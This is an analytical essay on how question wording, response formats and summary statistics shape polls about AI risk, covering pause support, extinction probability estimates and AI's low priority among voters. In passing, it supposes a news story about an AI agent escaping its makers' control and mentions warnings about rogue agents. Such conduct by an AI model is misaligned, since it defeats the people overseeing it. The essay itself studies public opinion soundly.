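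Quinnipiac presented slower development as a possible downside of safety standards, and 86% of respondents supported the standards. At least 9% of respondents must have accepted that downside without choosing "slow down" or "stop" in the other question. The 86% is therefore good evidence that people would accept slower development in return for safety, but it overstates how many want slower development for its own sake.

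### The 2023 pause polls

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans about the idea in several ways, and Pauketat and colleagues later used two of these versions in the AIMS survey. In one, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In the other, they read the critics' argument that AI research could bring enormous benefits. Both versions ended with the same question about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development.

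Support fell only three points, from 69% to 66%, when the question gave the critics' argument instead of the backers'. Both figures are shares of all respondents, so the same people apparently answered both versions, and some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. A split-sample experiment might have found a larger difference. But YouGov's own versions also gave similar results, with 60% support and 21% opposition in one that mentioned a counterargument.

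The AIMS figures were 5 to 11 points higher than YouGov's on the same questions. The AIMS survey took place one to three months later and used different panels. The choice of survey therefore seems to have affected the results more than whose argument people read.

Rethink Priorities tried to make the question more neutral by saying that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly mentioning that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, and Rethink Priorities thinks its wording may be the reason. It also offered a neutral answer, but that explains only part of the difference, because among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause, compared with 74% in YouGov's version with a counterargument.

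Another possible cause is the sample, which came from Prolific, an opt-in panel. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found that people on Prolific saw less risk from AI than people in a more representative sample. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample. That nine-point difference is as large as the gap between the Rethink Priorities result and YouGov's 60%, so the wording might have had no effect.

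But the sample can't explain every difference. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 55% favoured a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and got 70%, although its Prolific sample should, if anything, have been less worried. News about AI between January and April may have raised support. A 15-point gap between two polls with nearly the same wording is a reason not to attribute every difference to wording.

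### Which conclusions depend on the wording

The most reliable finding is that far more Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up. Only 8% in the AP-NORC poll and 2.5% in the AIMS survey thought development was too slow. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. When it gave people more detail, support for speeding it up rose to 15%, but support for slowing it down stayed at 72%. TIME reports that 82% preferred slowing down in another of the institute's polls.

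Supporters of a pause also outnumbered opponents in every 2023 poll that reported both figures. The smallest lead was 26 points, in the Rethink Priorities poll. This is good evidence that the idea was popular at the time, but weaker evidence that people had thought about the details, since many may have formed an opinion only when asked.

Whether polls show that most Americans want to stop AI development depends heavily on the question. When people could choose slowing development instead, 30% chose stopping it, but 63% in the AIMS survey agreed with a ban on smarter-than-human AI when they judged that proposal by itself. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because someone who prefers a slowdown might still accept a ban if the only alternative were no ban. The proposals also differed, since a company could stop trying to build smarter-than-human AI and continue to improve its chatbots.

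The share of people who think AI is developing too fast may not have grown as much as it seems. It was 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey and 64% in the 2026 AP-NORC poll. But 19% of AIMS respondents said they were uncertain, while almost all AP-NORC respondents gave one of the three main answers. Among people who gave one of those answers, the share rose from 60% to about 65%. Most of the apparent increase could therefore come from how the two polls handled uncertainty.

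The gap between the parties is also hard to interpret. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no clear difference between the parties on a pause. The different questions could explain the different results, but the growing gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls suggests that at least some of the change is real.

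## Asking people for the probability of catastrophe

Words such as "likely" and "significant" mean different things to different people, so researchers sometimes ask for a number instead. Numbers can depend even more on how the researcher asks. One group of college graduates estimated the probability of human extinction twice, and their median answer was 750,000 times lower the second time, when they were asked in a different way.

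### The 2022 public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a forecasting tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates from the opt-in panel Prolific the same questions about extinction.

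Everyone first answered in percentages, and the graduates' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In an interview on episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, recalls wondering whether the researchers had learned anything by asking the experts.

The institute then surveyed the same graduates again and gave them about ten examples of events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

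| Median probability by 2100 | Human extinction from any cause | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In the second round, at least half of the graduates rated human extinction as less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

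As with the Harvard audience, a few people changing their answers can move the median a long way, so these ratios don't show how much a typical person's answer changed. Karger describes a large change among the graduates, but the medians alone can't show how many of them changed their answers.

### Format or examples?

The institute changed the elicitation format, meaning the form in which it requested an answer, at the same time as it introduced the examples. Either change could have caused the drop. There are four possible combinations, and the survey covered two of them:

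| | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

An experiment could separate the effects of the answer format and the examples by randomly assigning new respondents to the four combinations. If people who saw the examples but answered in percentages still gave about 5%, the format would be responsible. If they gave something like 0.00001%, the examples would be responsible. Both could also contribute, or each could matter only in combination with the other.

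The graduates all answered in percentages first, so some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Random assignment would also solve this problem, because people would be answering for the first time.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement disagreed about which cause mattered more, and one suggested an experiment along these lines. Some people would see rare events described in percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and then answer in odds.

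### Why the answers might move

Asking for a percentage probably pushes answers up. People tend to think in whole percentages, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may say 1% because 0.00001% doesn't come to mind.

That can't be the whole explanation, because at least half of the graduates said 5% or more. Some people may use a fairly low percentage to mean "unlikely". Karger describes a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered "maybe like 15%".

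Asking people for odds in the form "1 in X" may lower the probabilities they give. People mostly hear odds in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, and "one in a million" is a common way to say "hardly ever". Respondents can also easily add three zeros to X, which divides the risk by a thousand.

Odds can also make the same risk feel larger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than something that happens to "1 in 20 people". If so, a person would give a lower probability in odds than in percentages to express the same level of worry. This fits the direction of the graduates' answers, but the effect seems far too small to explain a factor of 750,000.

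The examples may have acted as anchors, numbers that pull people's estimates towards them. When the institute asked again without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case their answers depended on which examples the researchers listed.

Anchors can make answers more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but in this case hearing the odds of another rare event raised the estimate and brought it closer to Karger's figure.

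Asking about an unlikely event can also make it seem more likely. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, note that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but overestimate them when prompted to think about the event. On this account, many of the graduates gave extinction no thought until the survey raised it.

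### Which answer is closer to the truth?

The odds may be as unreliable as the percentages, even though the graduates gave them after seeing how rare some events are. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a reason to distrust very low probabilities. When an expert calculates a tiny risk, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and the chance of a mistake may be much larger than the risk.

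Suppose someone's argument puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 15 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The possible mistake adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall risk, which makes the total about 150 times the original estimate. To justify 1 in 15 million, a person would need to be almost certain of their reasoning, and few survey respondents can have been that certain.

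Researchers can test which format gives more accurate answers by asking about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described such an experiment, led by a colleague, Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold up.

Even a clear result might not carry over to extinction. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out that unique events have no reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. An American's annual risk of dying in a flood, about 1 in 8 million, comes from counting deaths, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Karger hopes to work towards such events gradually, for instance by asking about the risk of death from lightning in 50 years' time, for which today's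 rate is a useful but imperfect guide.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

"Fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, or that the speaker has no idea. Karger expects a random person on the street to answer 50% when asked about a complex topic. In a poll about AI extinction, that answer would look like an alarming forecast even if the person had no idea.

Researchers can look for people who answer 50% because they have no opinion by checking whether far more people choose 50% than 45% or 55%. They can also explain the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. That should help people with an opinion express it correctly, but people without one would still need a "don't know" option.

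The graduates' medians of 5% and 2% are far below 50%, so fifty-fifty answers can't have set them. Such answers could have a large effect on an average.

### Mean, median and share above a threshold

Pollsters can summarise the same probabilities in ways that tell very different stories. In this invented example, ten people in each of three towns give the chance that AI will cause human extinction:

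| | Answers | Mean | Median | Share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford | Six say 1%, four say 50% | 20.6% | 1% | 40% |
| Millbrook | All ten say 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Stonebridge | Four say 1%, six say 5% | 3.4% | 5% | 0% |

Ashford is the most worried town by the mean and the least worried by the median. If its four answers of 50% meant "I don't know" and the pollster removed them, its mean would fall from 20.6% to 1%.

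The mean is especially unreliable when people answer in odds. If 999 people say 1 in 15 million and one person says 50%, the mean is about 1 in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from that one person. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the high answers are, but it also hides a worried minority, as in Ashford.

An alternative is the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. For 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, it is 1 in 10,000. However, a single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some superforecasters in the tournament gave exactly zero.

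The share of respondents who put the probability at or above some threshold makes a good headline, but it depends on the threshold chosen. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, while 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more. A reporter could use the same answers to write that nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance.

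### Are experts affected too?

The institute had not tried the odds question on its experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even a smaller effect could be very large, since a drop by a factor of only 1,000 would take the experts' median probability of extinction from AI from 3% to 0.003%.

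Other research gives some reason to expect the response scale to affect people's answers. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1995), people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone, and their answers depended strongly on the scale. Forensic clinicians, who assess such patients professionally, showed the same pattern. In later studies, clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small values, and training them to make these judgments did not remove the effect.

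Specialists can also struggle with a probability scale. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who marked several probabilities on a line from 0 to 1. They seemed to space them partly so the marks looked neat. Asking the experts to imagine 100 patients didn't solve the problem, because the disease was so rare that they found this hard.

The way a question is framed also affects AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used two kinds of question about future milestones, one for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year and the other for the year by which the probability would reach a given level. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2050 should also name 2050 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, but the choice of question affected the answers for every milestone.

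The best evidence in favor of asking for numerical probabilities comes from geopolitical forecasting. Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, co-authored a study in which forecasters could consistently distinguish between small differences in probability. Precise numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But researchers can check forecasts of atrocities against what happens, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, which nobody can do with human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

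Because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 before 2100, the institute also asked tournament participants to predict each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of experts who predicted these answers best put the risk of extinction at 1.1%, compared with 32% for the fifth who predicted them worst. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments better. Another possibility is that people assume others agree with them. An expert with an unusually high estimate would then predict other people's answers badly, however good the arguments for that estimate.

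### The 2025 expert panel dispute

In late 2025, the institute published results from LEAP, its panel of AI experts, and one question caused a dispute. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that time, say each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

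Critics pointed out that the share of a panel expected to choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%. Another expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 28% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake, would give the same answer.

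The institute corrected the wording of its report. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also said that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence. These are reasonable points, but correcting the report did not fix the answers of anyone who had misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and others may have done the same. A critic proposed asking for both the probability of rapid progress and the panel's likely verdict, which would still give the institute a question it could score.

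Another objection was that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Calling this "slow" might lead people to expect faster progress. The institute replied that "best match" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The dispute shows that experts can misunderstand a complicated question about probability, but it isn't evidence that they would give much lower numbers if asked for odds.

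### Using the public's number in a cost-benefit calculation

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion programme that would halve the risk of AI causing human extinction this century. It values each life at $1 million and counts only the eight billion people alive today.

| Risk without the programme | Expected lives saved | Value | Value compared with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 million | $80 trillion | 8,000 times the cost |
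| 1 in 30 million | About 133 | $133 million | 1/75 of the cost |

The same graduates gave both probabilities, so an official could justify or reject the programme by choosing which answer to use. Averaging the two would not help, because the ordinary average, about 1%, comes almost entirely from the percentage answer, and the geometric mean, about 1 in 39,000, may be a probability that nobody believes.

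The public is also an odd source for this number. Experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than educated members of the public on 38 forecasting tournament questions settled by mid-2025, though experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Officials who need a probability would do better to start with specialists, test whether the question format changes their answers, and use a wide range.

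They can also work backwards from the risk at which the programme breaks even, which is 1 in 400,000. The official then only needs to know whether the true risk is higher or lower. Giving an exact probability is harder, although mentioning 1 in 400,000 would anchor people's answers.

Comparing answers given in the same format is safer than relying on the numbers themselves. The graduates' median for AI extinction was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they used percentages, and 50% when they used odds, even though both medians were far lower with odds. Logic may explain some of that stability, since extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. But in the study of psychiatric patients, the probabilities people gave also depended on the scale, and they still predicted whether people thought a patient needed compulsory treatment. A pollster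 could therefore use probabilities to compare groups, or to follow one group over time, as long as the question stayed the same.

A cost-benefit calculation also requires an estimate of how much a policy would reduce the risk, which a single probability can't provide. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris propose asking how likely an event is if society adopts a particular policy. Respondents would have to give one probability with the policy and another without it. If people can't reliably tell 1 in 50 from 1 in 30 million, the difference between their two answers will be even less reliable than either answer.

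## Concern, priority and competition between fears

A poll question about a single risk can't show what people would give up to reduce it. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but respondents didn't have to weigh that concern against rent or hospital bills. When pollsters ask people to weigh AI against other problems, very few put it near the top.

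### Rating, ranking and naming

Pollsters can have people rate each problem separately, choose from a list, or name whatever comes to mind.

When respondents rate each problem separately, every problem can score high. Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026) reports that in April, 74% of Americans called money in politics a "very big" problem, 73% said the same of the cost of health care, 66% of inflation, and 64% each of the budget deficit and the parties' ability to work together. These shares add up to 341%, so Americans on average considered more than three of the five problems very big.

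Choosing from a list forces a trade-off, while an open question catches only what people think of in the few seconds before they answer.

The same people can therefore produce different top risks. Suppose that five colleagues of Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, rate their worry about three AI risks from 0 to 10:

| | Catastrophe | Job loss | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Priya | 2 | 10 | 8 |
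| Colin | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Mei | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tom | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 |

Misuse has the highest average, and a pollster could truthfully report that all five people are worried about it. But if the pollster asks for each person's biggest worry, job loss gets three votes, catastrophe gets two and misuse gets none, because misuse is everyone's second choice. If the pollster asks for each person's two biggest worries, misuse comes first again, with five votes.

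Catastrophe could come first if the question were open-ended. If that morning's news was about an AI agent that had escaped its makers' control, Dan and Priya might mention that before they thought of their jobs, and catastrophe would get four answers out of five.

In July 2026, Pew Research Center compared two ways of asking Americans which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about (*American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026). In one group, 1,793 people answered in their own words. Another 1,761 chose from a list of five issues, with space to write in another.

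| Issue | In their own words | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Government ethics or Donald Trump | 11% | 3%, written in |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not listed |
| No answer or don't know | 27% | 2% |

Some of the increases came from people who could pick an issue from a list but couldn't think of one themselves. But health care's share rose from about 6% to 19% even among people who gave an issue, so the list must have reminded many people of it. The list also drew answers away from issues it left out, such as government ethics. A policymaker who saw only the list version would learn almost nothing about how many people wanted to hear about AI.

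### AI's place among national issues

AI ranks low whether pollsters use lists or open questions. Jain reports that only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues in the poll by the magazine The Argument, where 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. About a week later, for its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16, and only 1% put AI first.

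For *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. From April to September 2026, 1% or fewer gave answers in the category "advancement of computers/technology".

| Poll in 2026 | What people did | Share for AI | Share for the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, 29 May–3 June | Listed their top two issues | 6% | |
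| Echelon Insights, 11–14 June | Chose two issues from 16 | 4% | 46% for the cost of living |
| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | 2%, including other technology | 27% |
| Gallup, April–September | Named the most important problem | 1% or less, including other technology | Up to 38% |

The Gallup and Pew figures may miss some worry about AI. Someone who answers "unemployment" because a chatbot has taken over their work would probably be counted as worried about the economy. But the Echelon poll listed AI as an option, so respondents didn't have to think of it themselves, and only 4% chose it.

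The September warnings about rogue AI agents don't seem to have changed the overall order of public concerns. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs still ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey just before the November elections.

AI also ranks low among public concerns outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

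### What people think might end humanity

Questions about national issues may make AI catastrophe look like a low priority, since voters usually think about the next few years. Polls can also compare AI with other things that could wipe out humanity.

From 31 July to 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. In 2023, YouGov had given people in Britain a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three:

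| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons (2024 figure includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The top answer depends on how researchers group the responses. Climate change came first in the open question, but many people had written only "war", which had its own category. When Rethink Priorities combined war with weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75%, ahead of 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined.

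The share of people who chose AI was almost twice as high when it was on the list, even though YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, while most people in the open survey gave three. Fewer picks should have made YouGov's figures lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. Seeing AI on a pollster's list would make it a more respectable answer. The year between the surveys could also have made a difference.

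Few people name AI as a cause of human extinction unprompted, but many give it a substantial probability when asked directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked a similar open question and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%. If the samples were at all comparable, most Americans who would put that chance at 15% or more wouldn't list AI among their top three causes.

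A limit of three answers can also create false differences between groups. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They were also much less likely to name climate change, so Rethink Priorities suggests they may simply have had an answer left over for AI. To find out whether they really worry more about AI, a pollster would have to ask people to rate it separately.

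AI also ranked low before chatbots became popular. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, Americans rated the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks. According to *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the survey report, "harmful consequences of AI" tied with synthetic biology as the least likely, at 45%. AI's impact score was the second lowest, above only the failure to address climate change, and AI comes last if likelihood and impact are multiplied. Natural disasters were rated the most likely risk and weapons of mass destruction the highest in impact, so the top risk depended on the measure.

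Ratings were much less useful for comparing problems within AI. In the same survey, people rated the importance of 13 challenges, including data privacy, surveillance, unemployment and the failure of critical AI systems. Average scores ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62. People apparently thought all 13 mattered, which gives little guidance to an official who can work on only two.

### Why expecting extinction doesn't make AI a priority

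The Argument's poll allows a rough check on whether people who expect extinction give AI a higher priority. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI in their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. Since 6% of all voters put AI in their top two, about 4% did so without calling extinction likely.

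| | Share of all voters | Put AI in their top two | Rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction is likely | 27% | 2% | About 7% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 4% | About 5% |

Rounding makes these figures approximate, and 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. But expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to whether voters treated AI as a priority. Most who did so didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

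One explanation is that the belief is shallow. Calling extinction "likely" has no consequences for respondents, and some may do so because the question has just introduced them to the idea. The small difference between 7% and 5% would be expected if many of the 27% had no firm view. Interviewing them again a month later would be a good test of this explanation.

Voters may also feel helpless. A voter who thinks extinction is likely but that no politician can prevent it has little reason to make it an election issue. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. That was the highest figure among 12 policy areas, followed by 33% for the budget deficit. This fits the idea that voters see nobody to turn to, but some of the 51% may just not know the parties' AI policies.

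Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a more emotional form of helplessness, in which people avoid thinking about AI extinction because reminders of death make them anxious. That could explain why they would rather talk about prices, but not why so few Britons named AI when asked about extinction, since 42% were willing to name nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

Distance in time is another possible explanation. Someone who expects extinction in 2090 can sensibly put this year's rent first. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results, think the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72% of people opposed an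 AI data centre in their community. Both results suggest that people react more strongly to AI when it is closer to their everyday lives, though neither is about extinction.

If this explanation is right, AI's low ranking could change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion in 2022, when polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue. The abortion example shows that such a change is possible, but a single example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how likely it is.

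The simplest explanation, which also applies to issues other than AI, is that people find other problems more urgent. In April, 73% of Americans told Pew that the cost of health care was a very big problem, but in July only 4% named health care as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. For the budget deficit, the figures were 64% and 1%. Few people would conclude that Americans don't care about medical bills. A large gap between concern and priority is normal for any problem that people weigh against the economy, so the gap for AI is weak evidence that their fear isn't sincere.

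Competition from other problems explains why most people put the economy first, but not why voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to choose AI. People who believe everyone will probably die should be more likely to choose it, unless their belief is shallow or the danger seems distant or impossible to prevent. A pollster could test the last two explanations by asking the 27% when they expect extinction and whether they think a government could stop it. If those who answered "soon" and "yes" ranked AI much higher than the rest, distance and helplessness would explain part of the gap between expecting extinction and prioritizing AI.

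### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other fears?

AI risks may also compete for attention. Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited through Prolific.

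Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

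The table shows the average effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Judgment | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
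|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people see AI as slightly more capable of existential harm, with a rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the scores for those harms would have fallen, but only one of the seven results was negative.

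The drop of 0.42 in May is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found a small rise instead. The drop was probably a fluke, although only the May experiment included British people, and the headlines might have affected them differently.

Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was both more likely and more able to cause immediate harm than existential harm. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried" about present risks, but the study's main questions didn't measure worry.

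The impact ratings are also hard to take literally, because respondents rated existential and immediate risks as having about the same impact if they occurred. Some may not have taken the premise seriously, like the Germans who rated criminal misuse of AI as worse than the destruction of humanity.

A bigger limitation is that ratings are poor at detecting competition between fears, because people who have just read about extinction can raise their score for it without lowering their score for bias. To see whether one fear displaces another, researchers could have people divide 100 points, or an imaginary budget, among several AI problems after reading the headlines, so that giving more to extinction would mean giving less to something else. The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people think present harms are less serious, but they don't show whether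 people would give those harms a smaller share of a budget.

The same problem arises with lawmakers' attention, because their time is limited. Suppose a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and moves four of them from discrimination to runaway systems. The public may be as worried about discrimination as before, but the committee will spend less time on it. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study lawmakers or test what happens when newspapers carry extinction stories for months. In the university's article, Hoes makes the fairly modest claim that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

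Extinction warnings could even help with present harms by getting lawmakers interested in AI at all. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres. The survey measured what staff thought voters cared about, so it's only indirect evidence of how staff spent their own time. But it suggests that each AI risk may compete for attention more with the cost of living than with other AI risks.

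### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested AI messages in a format that forces a trade-off. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

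There were 18 messages, three for each theme. Each person saw four at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score. A message scores zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

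Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to press for laws against the danger. They argue that campaigners should build that pressure by appealing to more familiar worries. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to identify groups of people likely to respond to messages about AI risk. They had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, but the result supports the strategy they recommend.

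The scores are also relative, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages made people eager to sign a petition. And with only three messages per theme, a single low-scoring message can pull down the average. Mental health scored below zero largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Extinction might likewise have scored higher with different messages.

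The test also did not measure whether anyone acted. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore outperform other messages without leading many people to write to Congress. Children may be a safer theme for a campaign, because all three messages about them did consistently well.

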